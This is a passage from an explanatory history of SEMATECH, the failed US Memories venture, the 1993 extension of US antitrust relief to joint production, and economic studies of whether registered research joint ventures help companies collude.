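A lack of spillovers between companies does not rule out a subsidy either. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1962 that an inventor with sole control of an invention may still earn less than it is worth to society, because some customers would have paid more than the price. Whether a subsidy is worth its cost depends on the particular research.

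In *Sematech*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) acknowledged that spillovers might justify government support for research on chip manufacturing. They had found earlier that most of what a company learns by making chips stays inside it, but that a significant part reaches other companies.

All these estimates measure the effect of belonging to SEMATECH, which combined shared research, a 50 percent subsidy and registration under the 1984 act. They cannot separate the effect of antitrust relief from the rest, and they were not designed to detect collusion.

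### What members said it was worth

Companies that paid the dues were well placed to judge the benefits, but they had not measured them carefully. In *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research*, Link and Finan noted a "conspicuous absence" of detailed case studies of what companies gained from joint research, even though consortia had grown rapidly since 1984.

Link, Teece and Finan (1996) tried to estimate the rate of return on member companies' investment in SEMATECH. According to Flamm and Wang, the study used a sample of projects completed by April 1993 and members' own estimates of what the results had been worth to them. It counted a benefit as zero when a company would not guess at its value, so the calculated return probably understates the true one. But the values that companies did report were rough, since no member had tracked them consistently.

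The study measured only what members gained. If a project improved a furnace that non-members also bought, the study did not count the non-members' savings or any lower prices for computer buyers. It also did not estimate how membership had changed the companies' own research spending.

Individual companies made more specific claims to GAO. NCR said SEMATECH's programs had brought new technology into its factories 9 to 12 months sooner. Advanced Micro Devices expected future benefits worth twice its dues. AT&T and Texas Instruments reported that 1991 was the first year they had at least broken even. Intel believed it had saved $200–300 million through better yields and more efficient production, while paying about $17 million a year, according to a 1992 press report that Irwin and Klenow cite. None of these companies could observe what it would have achieved without SEMATECH, and most of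 them wanted the federal money to continue.

John Horrigan, in a 1996 dissertation that Flamm and Wang summarize, examined how companies' share prices moved when SEMATECH announced technical results, on the theory that investors would pay more for companies that stood to gain. Prices rose strongly for members that both made chips and used them in their own products, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard. They moved little for companies that mainly sold chips, such as Intel and Texas Instruments. Horrigan also found some evidence that non-members gained.

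That pattern makes sense if SEMATECH lowered the cost of making chips and competition forced chipmakers to pass the savings on to their customers. It also shows a weakness in Irwin and Klenow's sample, which included none of the companies whose share prices responded most.

### Chip yields and equipment suppliers

GAO, which followed SEMATECH's technical progress from year to year, thought in July 1992 that the consortium was on schedule to show by the end of that year that it could make chips with 0.35-micron lines using only American equipment. SEMATECH and several of its members expected this to bring American equipment level with Japan's, but the original goal had been to overtake Japan.

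American factories were far behind Japanese ones. In early comparisons, 80 to 90 percent of wafers made it through an American production line, compared with 98 percent in Japan, according to the National Academies' *The U.S. Experience*. Japan also led in yield, the percentage of chips that pass their electrical test. The table shows average yields from VLSI Research, a market research firm, as published by GAO, along with Japan's lead in percentage points.

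| Year | Japanese yield | American yield | Japan's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 45% | 55% | −10 |
| 1986 | 75% | 60% | 15 |
| 1987 | 79% | 60% | 19 |
| 1988 | 81% | 67% | 14 |
| 1989 | 85% | 74% | 11 |
| 1990 | 89% | 80% | 9 |
| 1991 | 93% | 84% | 9 |

If a wafer holds 200 chips and costs $1,000 to process, raising the yield from 60 to 84 percent cuts the cost of each good chip from $8.33 to $5.95.

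VLSI Research credited SEMATECH with reducing Japan's lead in yields from 15 points in 1986 to 9 in 1991. The timing fits only part of that claim. The lead was widest in 1987, at 19 points, and fell to 14 in 1988. SEMATECH's factory did not complete its first chips until March 1989, and the consortium turned to equipment projects only that May. Staff from competing companies had begun comparing notes by then, which may have helped a little, but the companies' own efforts must account for most of the early improvement. SEMATECH could have contributed more to the gains of 1990 and 1991, when American yields rose by 10 points and Japanese yields by 8.

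There is better evidence that the consortium helped equipment suppliers, at least for a time. By 1989 four of the world's top five equipment makers were Japanese, according to GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Strengthen the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (1990). Members then began buying more American equipment. Motorola had expected to equip a new factory mostly with foreign machines, but by 1992 it planned to buy almost 80 percent of the machines from American companies. Intel moved $150 million of planned purchases from foreign to American suppliers.

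In 1990 SEMATECH's members adopted guidelines under which they were to share their plans with key suppliers and report how machines performed over time. When GAO interviewed executives of 26 supplier companies, 23 said relations with these members had improved since then.

These changes came soon after SEMATECH changed course to help suppliers, and the companies connected the two. But some of the buying may have been meant to keep American suppliers in business, and such purchases do not prove that the machines had become better than Japanese ones. The projects also had mixed results. GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Develop and Transfer Manufacturing Technology* (1991) reported that two of the main ones were behind schedule, and the stepper maker GCA closed in 1993 despite the money spent on its machines.

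Flamm and Wang tested whether suppliers that joined SEMI/SEMATECH, the suppliers' organization, did more research than nonmembers. Their main estimates were increases in research spending of 0.4 and 1.1 percent of sales, but both were smaller than their standard errors. The suppliers varied too much for the method to show whether the consortium had made any difference.

SEMATECH's emphasis on equipment also affects the theory. According to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, about 80 percent of its research money supported projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years. Work so close to the market usually has small spillovers, because a company can keep the results to itself. But SEMATECH's results were in machines that suppliers wanted to sell to everyone. After SEMATECH gave up its members' year of exclusive access in 1991, spillovers to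 outsiders must have increased, strengthening the case for public money.

### Why American chip makers recovered

SEMATECH's reputation comes mostly from the recovery of the American chip industry. American companies' share of the world market rose from 34.9 percent in 1990 to 36.5 percent in 1991, according to the market research firm Dataquest, and by 1994 they led the world again. GAO would not say how much of this was due to SEMATECH. AT&T warned GAO that American companies usually held their share in recessions and lost share when the market recovered. This time their share kept rising, but SEMATECH was only one of several possible reasons.

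The chip agreement of 1986 was another. Japan promised to stop its companies from dumping chips in the United States and other countries, and the US Commerce Department set minimum prices for each Japanese producer based on that producer's costs. In a side letter, Japan acknowledged the American industry's expectation that foreign companies would have more than 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years, about twice their share at the time. The United States soon accused Japan of breaking the agreement, and in April 1987 it imposed 100 percent tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods, including computers and televisions.

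The minimum prices helped few American chipmakers, because most had already stopped making DRAM chips. The higher prices mainly benefited Texas Instruments, Micron and the Japanese producers themselves, while American computer makers paid more for memory. The promise about the Japanese market could have done more for the industry as a whole. If Japan bought two-fifths of the world's chips, raising the foreign share there from 10 to 20 percent would have moved 4 percent of the world market from Japanese companies to foreign ones. Foreign companies reached 20 percent at the end of 1992, though some would have gained sales in Japan without an agreement.

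The yen also roughly doubled in value against the dollar between 1985 and 1988, which made Japanese chips more expensive abroad. VLSI Research told GAO that by 1992 processing a wafer cost about the same in Japan as in the United States, mainly because of the stronger yen and Japan's higher costs for labor, land and financing. At first the stronger yen also made Japan's market share look larger. In dollars, chip sales of 24 billion yen in Japan were worth $100 million at 240 yen to the dollar, but $200 million at 120 yen. This exaggerated the American decline of the late 1980s and probably delayed signs of recovery.

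The personal computer boom also greatly increased demand for microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs. American companies were strongest in microprocessors, so this shift in demand alone could have raised the American share of the chip market. If American companies make 20 percent of memory chips and 80 percent of microprocessors, and customers spend equally on both, the Americans have half of the market. If microprocessors grow to 70 percent of spending, the American share rises to 62 percent, even though no company has improved.

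The chips that American companies went on to make weaken the claim that SEMATECH saved the industry. The consortium worked on manufacturing, so its effect should have been clearest in memory chips, where products are nearly identical and the cheapest producer has the advantage. But American companies generally did not return to memory, and by 2004 DRAM made up only about 11 percent of American chip shipments, according to the National Academies. SEMATECH may have improved the factories that microprocessor makers also need, but Intel's lead depended at least as much on its designs and the software written for them.

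Japanese companies also had their own troubles. Samsung and other Korean companies entered the DRAM business in the 1980s, helped by the minimum prices that the chip agreement imposed on their Japanese competitors. In the early 1990s Samsung became the world's largest DRAM maker. Korean sales took business from Japan, which helped American companies regain first place even though it did not add to the American share. Japan's economy then slumped after its stock and property prices collapsed. Japanese chip makers relied heavily on domestic customers, and many belonged to large electronics groups that now had less money to invest.

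Irwin and Klenow thought the weaker dollar, the chip agreement and the shift from memory to microprocessors might explain most of the American recovery. They also noticed that the industry's profits began to recover in 1988, before SEMATECH had made any chips. The consortium probably improved American factories and helped some suppliers survive, but the evidence suggests that the industry would have recovered without it, perhaps somewhat later and using more Japanese machines.

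### The CHIPS Act and spillovers abroad

Interest in SEMATECH revived after the CHIPS Act of 2022 provided about $53 billion for chip manufacturing and research in the United States. In his 2025 essay, Rodgers, the former head of Cypress Semiconductor, presented the consortium as a warning against such subsidies. His evidence about dues and exclusive contracts concerns who could share in the benefits, not how large they were.

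Critics of subsidies fear that they prop up inefficient companies and lead other governments to retaliate with subsidies of their own. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, point out that subsidies can still have positive effects worldwide in an industry whose benefits cross borders. Chip making is plausibly such an industry, because companies learn by producing and some of what they learn reaches companies in other countries.

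Such spillovers weaken the argument Congress heard in 1987. If American research also helps Japanese companies, it does less to put American companies ahead, even though it may be worth more to the world. GAO saw this difficulty in 1992. By then IBM was developing a new generation of DRAM with Toshiba of Japan and Siemens of Germany, Advanced Micro Devices had agreed to develop and make another kind of memory chip with Fujitsu, and several members were building factories in Europe and Asia. GAO therefore warned that a stronger position for American companies would not necessarily mean more jobs in the United States.

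## US Memories and the 1993 extension to joint production

SEMATECH developed ways to make chips but did not sell any. In June 1989 seven of its members proposed a joint company, US Memories, to make and sell DRAM. The 1984 act did not cover joint production, and Congress was already considering bills to extend it. US Memories collapsed after seven months, but Congress extended the act to cover joint production in 1993.

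### A plan to make memory chips

Memory chips were scarce and expensive in 1988. Most American chip makers had stopped making them a few years earlier, so American computer makers had to wait for Japanese chips and suspected that their Japanese competitors got them first. According to Physics Today's *Transpacific and Transatlantic Alliances Emerge in Chip Industry*, two trade associations set up a task force to look for an American source. In March 1989 Sanford Kane, an IBM vice president, told chip makers that IBM would license its DRAM technology to a group of American companies. He then left IBM to run US Memories.

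The founders were three computer makers (IBM, Digital Equipment and Hewlett-Packard) and four chip makers (Intel, Advanced Micro Devices, National Semiconductor and LSI Logic). Kane hoped as many as twenty other companies would join and own more than half of the venture. The members were to invest $500 million and borrow the same amount, build several factories and start selling IBM's 4-megabit chip in 1991. They also had to promise to buy an agreed share of their memory chips from US Memories. Unlike SEMATECH, the company would not ask for federal money.

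### The antitrust question

The founders were one another's customers and competitors, and they expected to need the Justice Department's approval. When they announced the plan, Kane had not yet requested a formal opinion, but his lawyers thought it would be favorable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Joining Hands in the Semiconductor Race* (1989). Charles Stark, a section head in the Antitrust Division, told the newspaper that antitrust law had "no specific bar to manufacturing".

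The companies' supporters wanted more than that. According to Stockdale (1993), in *Antitrust and International Competitiveness*, Intel chairman Gordon Moore and others told a House committee in 1989 that legal uncertainty discouraged joint production.

US Memories had a fairly strong legal case. Only three American companies still made DRAM for sale (Texas Instruments, Motorola and Micron) and none of them joined, so the venture would have added a competitor to the market. The government had also accepted a harder case in 1984, when the Federal Trade Commission let General Motors and Toyota, the world's largest and third-largest car makers, build a small car together in the United States. *From the United States to Europe*, a 1992 law journal note, reports that the companies could make no more than 250,000 cars a year, for twelve years, and that the Commission severely restricted the information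 they could exchange.

A private suit was still possible. T.J. Rodgers of Cypress Semiconductor, who had also opposed SEMATECH, promised to sue if US Memories ever made a product that competed with his. Kane replied that lawyers had given him opinions that the venture broke no antitrust law.

### Why the companies backed out

The shortage ended before Kane could raise the money. A one-megabit DRAM cost about $40 in June 1988, $14 a year later and $6 by December 1989. Companies that had wanted a guaranteed supply could now buy elsewhere, and the promise to buy from US Memories became a burden. Suppose a computer maker needs a million chips a year and has promised to buy a quarter of them from the venture. If US Memories has to charge $10 to cover its costs while other suppliers charge $6, the computer maker pays an extra $1 million a year.

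Sun Microsystems and Apple declined to join. Sun's chairman, Scott McNealy, said that as long as he had a reasonably consistent supply, "I don't care where it comes from." Even if a company like Sun expected another shortage, it had little reason to invest in US Memories, because if the venture succeeded, the extra supply would lower prices for every buyer, including those that had not invested.

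Kane reduced the plan to a single factory, with $150 million from members and $200 million from Wall Street. In exchange, he needed guaranteed buyers for at least 75 percent of the output. By late December the seven founders had pledged $170 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prospects Fade for U.S. Memories* (1989), but no other company had joined.

On January 10, 1990, Kane met the founders and four undecided companies in a Dallas hotel. The venture's chairman, Wilfred Corrigan of LSI Logic, put up a poster listing the companies, with blank columns for the money each would invest and the chips it would buy. The eleven companies could not commit even $150 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chip Venture Lacked Money and Customers* (1990), and IBM and Digital were the only computer makers that would promise to buy a significant share of their chips from the venture. The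 founders' original commitments had depended on others investing too, which may explain why the earlier $170 million shrank.

Kane announced the end of US Memories on January 15. He blamed American companies for thinking "tactically, not strategically". Corrigan accused Japanese chip makers of advertising price cuts and new factories to keep their American customers from joining, but the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Memories Folds Up, Cites Lack of Interest* (1990) reported no firm evidence of sabotage. An AT&T executive who had considered joining blamed the growing supply of chips and their falling prices.

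None of them blamed antitrust law, although Kane and Corrigan had good reason to mention it if it had kept investors away. Rodgers's threat may have worried some of the undecided companies. But legal protection would not have brought US Memories any customers, and companies that would not promise to buy its chips had little reason to pay for its factory. The evidence clearly suggests that the venture failed because its members were unwilling to invest and buy.

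Two of the founders announced deals with foreign companies. A week after the collapse, Intel agreed to sell memory chips made by NMB Semiconductor, a Japanese company, and two days later IBM said it would develop a 64-megabit chip with Siemens of Germany. Intel and IBM said they would have made these deals even if US Memories had gone ahead.

### The dispute over joint production

The campaign for a new law continued without US Memories. The campaign's best-known academic supporters, Thomas Jorde and David Teece, wanted Congress to encourage cooperation in production and possibly in distribution and marketing. According to Stockdale, a business school professor who wrote a detailed reply, they argued that companies repeatedly change a design as they find problems in production, rather than finishing their research first. Products also become obsolete quickly, and a small company may have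 no factory of its own. They argued that a joint venture limited to research may therefore lose the advantage of its invention while each member works out how to make it.

Stockdale accepted that this might justify ventures of two or three companies doing applied research. He did not think it justified an industry-wide consortium, because large groups make decisions slowly and members rarely share their best technology. The argument also fits US Memories poorly, since the company planned to start with a design IBM had already finished.

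Supporters also argued that a modern factory cost more than one company could afford. Stockdale answered that thirteen Japanese companies were making memory chips in thirty plants. If a factory was too expensive for one American company, two or three could share it without bringing in the rest of the industry.

His main objection was that joint production could reduce output. Spillovers can justify joint research, but production has no comparable problem. Competitors who share a factory also have to decide together how much it will make.

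They can raise prices this way even if each sells its share of the output separately. Suppose two companies make the same chip at a cost of $40, and the market price in dollars is 100 minus the number of chips sold, in thousands. If they compete normally, each makes 20,000 chips, the price is $60 and each earns $400,000. Suppose they then close their own plants and buy from a joint factory, which also makes chips for $40 but charges its owners $55. At that cost, each company chooses to sell 15,000 chips, and the price rises to $70. Each earns $225,000 from its sales and another $225,000 as half-owner of the factory, or $450,000 in total. Customers pay $10 more per chip and get a quarter fewer chips, even though the companies never discussed what to charge them.

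Foreign competition can prevent this, because the two American companies cannot charge $70 if a Japanese company offers unlimited chips at $60. Jorde and Teece relied on such competition to keep joint ventures from raising prices. Stockdale thought it a weaker safeguard for production than for research, because governments can stop goods at the border more easily than ideas. A $10 tariff on the Japanese chip would make the $70 price possible again. A venture could also register while imports were plentiful and ask for protection from them afterward. US Memories is an example of this danger, since Kane said at its launch that "enhancing the anti-dumping measures" would be vital.

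The two sides also disagreed about whether companies needed relief. Attorney General Richard Thornburgh had written in 1988 that the fear of treble damages was enough to discourage worthwhile production ventures. But companies were already forming joint ventures, including more than 140 in semiconductors between January 1985 and July 1989. From 1984 to 1990, the Justice Department challenged three production ventures and the Federal Trade Commission four. Private antitrust suits of all kinds fell from 1,611 in 1977 to 452 in 1990. The American Bar Association's antitrust section looked for production ventures abandoned for reasons the proposed law would cure and found one.

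Stockdale's argument was stronger. His figures make it unlikely that antitrust law was blocking joint production on a large scale, though they cannot rule out that lawyers quietly discouraged some good projects.

### What Congress changed

Members of Congress proposed several kinds of relief in 1989 and 1990. Some bills would have created a safe harbor for ventures without market power, or exempted ventures that the government had approved in advance. Others covered joint marketing. In June 1990 the House chose the simplest approach, which was to add production to the 1984 act and leave marketing and sales fully exposed to antitrust liability (Ball 1991, *Rule of Reason Analysis in Intellectual Property Joint Ventures*). The Senate did not act on that bill but passed a similar one in the next Congress. The House adjourned before voting on it. Both chambers agreed on a bill in May 1993, and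 the law took effect on June 10.

Congress justified the *National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993* cautiously, finding that the antitrust laws "may have been mistakenly perceived to inhibit procompetitive cooperative innovation arrangements". It found only that companies might have believed the law stopped useful ventures, not that the law had done so. Stockdale had already criticized this reasoning as an odd basis for legislation, and the bar association had been unable to confirm that the misunderstanding was widespread. If it was, Congress could have corrected it by confirming that the rule of reason applied. Limiting damages went further, because it reduced what a venture would owe if it did break the law.

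The amendments added the production of "a product, process, or service" and related testing to the activities that courts must judge under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of a production venture also get the limit on damages if they meet the conditions on location and nationality described below.

Congress kept several related activities outside this protection:

- Members may distribute the venture's product among themselves, but the act does not cover agreements on how they market it to others.
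- Agreements to divide markets between competitors get no protection.
- Members cannot use the act to protect limits on what they produce outside the venture, or exchanges of information about that production that the venture does not reasonably require.
- A venture that uses existing factories must make a new product or use a new technology there.

The last rule makes it harder for companies to combine their old plants and cut output. Stockdale had complained that an earlier version did not define "new", so that a sterling silver garlic press might qualify. Congress did not add a definition. It also set no limit on the members' combined market share and did not require them to do research together. The two companies in the example above could still get the act's protection by building a new factory, though a court could condemn their $55 charge under the rule of reason.

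Congress also told courts to consider "worldwide capacity" when defining a market, to the extent appropriate in the circumstances. Suppose a venture's members can make 60 million of the 100 million chips that American factories could produce each year, and factories worldwide could produce a billion. The members have 60 percent of American capacity but only 6 percent of the world's. The worldwide figure is the better measure if foreign factories can easily send more chips to the United States. If a quota limits imports to 100 million chips a year, the members have 60 million of the 200 million chips available to American buyers, or 30 percent. The qualification about circumstances lets a court take such barriers into account.

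### The location and nationality conditions

Congress granted antitrust relief in 1984 without requiring ventures to help the United States compete abroad, but in 1993 it added such a requirement for joint production. The limit on damages applies to a production venture only if its principal production facilities are in the United States or its territories. Every member, and everyone who controls a member, must also be American or come from a country whose antitrust law treats Americans at least as well as its own people in joint production ventures.

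The second condition requires a country to apply the same rules on production ventures to American companies as to its own, however strict those rules are. A country that exempts its own companies but not American ones fails this condition. The table shows how the condition works for ventures that have notified the government.

| Members | Main factory | Are damages for production limited to actual losses? |
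|---|---|---|
| Two American companies | Texas | Yes |
| Two American companies | Malaysia | No |
| An American and a Japanese company | Texas | Yes, if Japanese law treats American partners as well as Japanese ones |
| An American company and the American subsidiary of a foreign group whose home country favors its own companies | Texas | No |

In the last case the American partner also loses the protection, because one member that fails the test disqualifies the whole venture's production. Companies therefore have to check who controls their partners, and a production venture must disclose the nationality of its members and their owners when it notifies the government.

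A venture that fails either condition loses only the limit on damages for its production, so it may owe treble damages if that production breaks antitrust law. A venture with its factory in Malaysia, for example, is still legal. Courts still judge it under the rule of reason, and it can recover its legal costs from a plaintiff who brings a baseless suit. Any joint research by the same companies keeps the limit on damages.

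The final law was more open to foreign companies than SEMATECH, which had refused foreign members, or an earlier House bill, which would have denied protection to any production venture with more than 30 percent foreign ownership. A Japanese company could own most of a protected venture if it built the factory in the United States and Japanese law met the test. The issue also drew interest abroad, and the Congressional Record's *Antitrust Policy* entry for 1992 lists a letter from the European Commission on participation in joint production ventures.

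These conditions have little to do with protecting competition. A customer who loses $10 million because of an illegal agreement can recover $30 million if the factory is in Malaysia but not if it is in Texas, though the harm is the same. Congress used the damages rule to reward companies for producing in the United States and to encourage other countries to treat American companies equally. The location rule favors American factories over American ownership, so it would have done little for Intel's arrangement with NMB, whose plants were then in Japan.

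### How much the extension mattered

Congress wanted to know whether the law improved American competitiveness. It ordered the Attorney General to list the registered ventures every year for six years, along with any federal antitrust cases against them. The Attorney General also had to report on trends in the industries where production ventures were most common, and on how the home countries of foreign participants treated American companies.

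The number of production ventures the extension made possible is unclear, and counting registrations would not reveal it. By the mid-1980s, companies were forming more than 400 joint ventures a year, each with two or three firms, without this protection, so many of the ventures that registered after 1993 would probably have gone ahead anyway. The extension was most useful to companies that already had money and customers but worried about a private suit, and it could not have rescued US Memories.

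## Do registered research ventures collude?

Companies notified the Justice Department of few joint production ventures in the first years after the 1993 extension, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Collaborative R&D*. Joint research was more popular. By the end of 1999 companies had registered 785 ventures under the 1984 act and its amendments, according to *Collusion through Joint R&D* (Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts 2010). Economists have used these filings to look for signs that members went on to fix prices or limit output.

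### The ventures and their members

The 785 ventures had 5,755 for-profit members. On average, about 52 new ventures formed each year. *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* (Sovinsky 2022) charts new filings, which rise until 1993 and then fall, with telecommunications declining first.

Computing accounted for more than 10 percent of filings. In Sovinsky's data for 1986 to 2001, 246 ventures were relevant to computer and electronics makers, 140 to coal and petroleum companies, and 94 to broadcasting and telecommunications companies. A venture can count toward more than one industry.

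Duso and his colleagues could match only 1,013 of the 5,755 members to a database of companies listed on American stock exchanges, mainly because the others were too small. On average, the matched members held 15 percent of their market and spent $144 million a year on research. Listed companies in the same industries that had not joined a venture averaged 7 percent and $2.6 million.

Many venture members were competitors. Duso and colleagues call a venture horizontal for a company if it includes at least one of that company's direct competitors, and vertical if it includes none. They treat two companies as competitors if their main business has the same four-digit industry code. Their data include 5,987 cases of a listed company belonging to a venture in a given year. In 3,621 of these, or 60 percent, the company was in a venture with a competitor.

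### Whether the act increased joint research

The rise in filings until 1993 does not show that the act caused more joint research. Link and Bauer documented in 1989 that companies had cooperated informally before 1984, and some early filings probably covered work already under way. Sovinsky leaves out 1985 for this reason.

The figure of 52 ventures a year isn't comparable to the seven pure research ventures a year that the National Science Foundation's lawyer found in the late 1970s. Companies had no reason to tell the government about joint research until 1984, when reporting it became a way to limit their antitrust damages.

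Companies also had other reasons to cooperate more. Sovinsky cites a survey of 4,182 technology alliances, in which the most common motives were access to a market, complementary technologies, faster innovation and shared research. In the same years the federal government started programs such as the Advanced Technology Program, which matched companies' spending on joint research. Issues in Science and Technology complained that hardly anyone had tried to evaluate these policies. The act may well have encouraged some ventures, but nobody has shown how many.

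The economic case for the act was that companies do too little research when rivals share the benefits. The published figures suggest, however, that ventures were more common where companies already did a lot of research. Judging by the averages, listed members spent about 1.7 percent of their assets on research each year and non-members 0.2 percent. Sovinsky also cites a European study which found that companies were more likely to form research ventures in concentrated industries that already did a lot of research. These comparisons give no sign that the act mainly helped industries where research was scarce, but they do not settle the question, because an industry can spend heavily and still neglect the kind of research that rivals would copy.

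Later work by Banal-Estañol, Duso and colleagues found that research spending fell among venture members with similar technologies. Irwin and Klenow had also found a fall in spending at SEMATECH. In both cases, the fall could mean either less duplication or less effort. By contrast, Duso and colleagues found that research spending rose when companies joined vertical ventures, whose members did not compete with one another for sales.

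### How joint research can help a cartel

A cartel has to agree on a price, notice when a member undercuts it, and punish that member. Economists have described several ways joint research can help with all three.

The simplest way a research venture can help companies collude is by bringing together people who can also talk about prices. Joint research can also make companies more alike. If one company makes a chip for $30 and another for $50, they will disagree about the best price for a cartel to charge. If they share a process that lets both make it for $30, they can agree more easily. A valuable joint project also gives each partner more to lose by cheating on a cartel. Suppose a company could gain $10 million by undercutting the cartel but would lose $8 million in the price war that followed. It would do better to cheat. If its partners would also shut it out of a research project worth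 $3 million, it would do better to keep to the cartel's price.

Joint research does not always make collusion easier. In one model that Sovinsky cites, companies that develop a product together find it harder to collude. One likely reason is that their products end up more alike, so a small price cut wins more customers. In a 2008 experiment, however, the economist Sigrid Suetens found that cooperating on research made it easier for players to collude on price. Experiments are good at isolating causes, but these players did not risk prison for colluding, as real executives do.

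Companies in research ventures have fixed prices. Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty to fixing the price of DRAM and paid more than $732 million in fines. Micron also took part but avoided criminal fines by seeking amnesty. Sovinsky points out that these companies had belonged to various research ventures, including SEMATECH. This is weaker evidence that research ventures encourage collusion than it sounds, since Micron had left SEMATECH in 1992, years before the price fixing. Large companies in a concentrated industry also have many other chances to meet. In a later case, the Justice Department said that makers of disc drives had discussed prices at meetings of their trade organization.

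The oil industry is a similar case. Duso and colleagues write that in 1990 the authorities found six oil companies with overlapping research ventures guilty of sharing price information. Sovinsky writes more cautiously that the same litigation produced evidence of this sharing. She says the companies shared the information through direct contacts, press releases and posted prices, but she does not claim that they used the research ventures to do it.

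Individual cases therefore cannot show whether research ventures cause collusion, and they include only the cartels that got caught. The statistical studies try to avoid both problems by looking at how companies in general behaved.

### The 1993 leniency policy

Sovinsky's test depends on a change in how the Justice Department treated companies that confessed. Since 1978 the Department had offered leniency, a promise not to bring criminal charges, to companies that reported their own cartels. Few companies applied, and the Department revised the policy in August 1993. Leniency became automatic for a company that came forward before any investigation, and the Department could also grant it afterward. Leniency covered all the company's directors, officers and employees who cooperated. In 1994 the Department made a similar offer to individuals, so an employee could report a cartel without the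 employer's consent.

Only the first company to apply receives full protection, which gives each member of a cartel a reason to confess before the others do. In a cartel that fixed the price of graphite electrodes, which are used to make steel, the first company to report paid no fine, the second paid $32.5 million, the third $110 million and the fourth $135 million. Applications rose from about one a year under the old policy to more than one a month. The average criminal fine after 1996 was higher than the largest one before 1995, which was $6 million.

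The new policy made cartels riskier but did nothing to make joint research less useful. That difference is what Sovinsky needed for her test.

Suppose a research venture costs a company $5 million to join and offers $3 million worth of research, plus $4 million in profit from a cartel that the venture makes easier to run. The company joins because it expects $7 million in return. If the leniency policy reduces the expected cartel profit to $1 million, the venture is worth only $4 million and the company stays out. A company that expected $6 million from the research alone would join either way. If companies joined fewer ventures overall after the policy changed, some of them had presumably valued the ventures for collusion.

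### Did companies join fewer ventures?

Sovinsky listed the ventures each company could have joined each year and recorded which it joined. In 1986, for example, AT&T could choose among three ventures that had a telecommunications member, and it joined one. Two new ventures the next year brought its choices to four, and it joined two.

She then estimated how the leniency policy changed the chance of joining, adjusting for the company's size and available cash, the number of members, the expected effect on its research spending, and other differences. She concentrated on three industries in which rivals often shared ventures and had faced antitrust suits. Because market boundaries are debatable, she tried several market definitions for each industry. The table gives the average fall in the chance of joining a venture and the range of the statistically significant estimates.

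| Industry | Average fall | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and semiconductors | 41% | 21–90% |
| Telecommunications | 34% | 20–94% |
| Petroleum | 33% | 24–54% |

A computer or electronics maker had only about a 1.1 percent chance of joining any particular venture open to it in a given year, and the policy reduced this by about 0.3 percentage points. In computing, the chance fell most, by 57 to 90 percent, among makers of memory chips and microprocessors, the industry in which the DRAM cartel operated. Eric Helland worked with Sovinsky on earlier versions of the study, and a 2019 version put the average fall at 30 percent.

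Sovinsky also measured how much of a market the members of each venture controlled. Her index adds up the squares of their market shares and divides the total by the same sum for the whole industry. In a market where four companies have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, a venture between the two largest scores 0.83 and a venture between the two smallest scores 0.17. A cartel of the two largest could raise prices more, so the policy would be expected to discourage that venture more. It had this effect in computing and petroleum refining, and among companies in telecommunications research. Long-distance telephone companies joined fewer ventures after 1993 but still preferred the ones with the most market power.

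Several checks support her reading. When she pretended that the policy had changed in a different year, the effect nearly always disappeared. The policy also had no detectable effect on companies' research spending or patents, so a general retreat from research does not explain the fall. Congress also extended the act to production in the year the policy changed, which should have increased filings.

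When Sovinsky pooled companies from all industries, the chance of joining fell by only 1.5 to 4 percent, much less than in the three industries. In the pooled data, the policy also had a weaker deterrent effect on ventures with more market power, the reverse of what the theory predicts. She warns that her index is hard to compare between industries, and collusion may be concentrated in a few of them. But she chose the three industries partly for their history of antitrust suits, so the falls of a third or more there are weak evidence about the typical registered venture.

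No single policy date fits every industry, either. Telecommunications companies reacted to the 1993 revision, while computer and petroleum companies reacted only after the offer to individuals, so Sovinsky used a later date for them. Choosing each date by when the industry changed makes it easier to find an effect. Her model also adjusts for each year separately, which removes the effects of events that affected every company that year but also absorbs much of the effect of a permanent policy change.

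Sovinsky mentions other events in those industries at about the same time: the boom in internet shares that began around 1995, the first smartphones in 1994, and reorganizations by telephone companies after the breakup of AT&T. Any of these could have changed the research that companies wanted to share.

Honest companies may also have become more careful. After 1993, a sales manager who said too much at a joint meeting put the company at greater risk, because any competitor in the room could report it first. A cautious lawyer might have advised against a venture with rivals even if nobody intended to fix prices. Fewer companies would then have joined because of the legal risk of legitimate cooperation, which had worried Congress in 1984. Sovinsky's data cannot distinguish this caution from the loss of a cartel's profits as a cause of the decline.

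### What happened to members' market shares

Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts looked at companies' sales after they joined a research venture. If a venture lowers its members' costs, they can charge less and take sales from outsiders, so their market share should rise. If the members collude, they cut output to raise the price and lose some customers to outsiders, so their market share should fall.

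In a small example, five identical companies make chips at a cost of $40 each, and the price is $100 minus $1 for every thousand chips sold. Each company chooses its output, and two of them form a venture. The profits in the table exclude research costs.

| What the two members do | Their combined market share | Price | Profit per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | $50.00 | $100,000 |
| Cut their cost to $34 and compete | 54% | $48.00 | $196,000 |
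| Collude without cutting costs | 25% | $52.00 | $72,000 |
| Cut their cost to $34 and collude | 34% | $50.80 | $141,000 |
| Cut their cost to $20 and collude | 54% | $48.00 | $392,000 |

When the members' share falls in this example, the price has risen and customers are worse off. But a rising share does not prove that the members are competing. In the last row they are colluding, yet the share and price are the same as in the second row. Customers pay less than before the venture, but they would have paid only $43.33 if the members had cut their costs by the same amount and kept competing. The published version of the study, *Collusion Through Joint R&D* (2014), calls a fall in market share a sufficient condition for identifying collusion.

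The study covered listed companies from 1986 to 1999. It adjusted for each company's usual market share, its research spending and conditions in its industry. The table gives the 2010 version's estimates of the effect of membership on market share, added up over three years.

| Kind of membership | Change in market share, percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Any venture | +0.19 | 0.58 |
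| Vertical ventures | +3.37 | 1.98 |
| Horizontal ventures | −0.17 | 0.57 |
| Horizontal, few competitors met | +0.43 | 0.78 |
| Horizontal, moderate number met | −0.93 | 0.54 |
| Horizontal, many competitors met | −2.82 | 1.35 |

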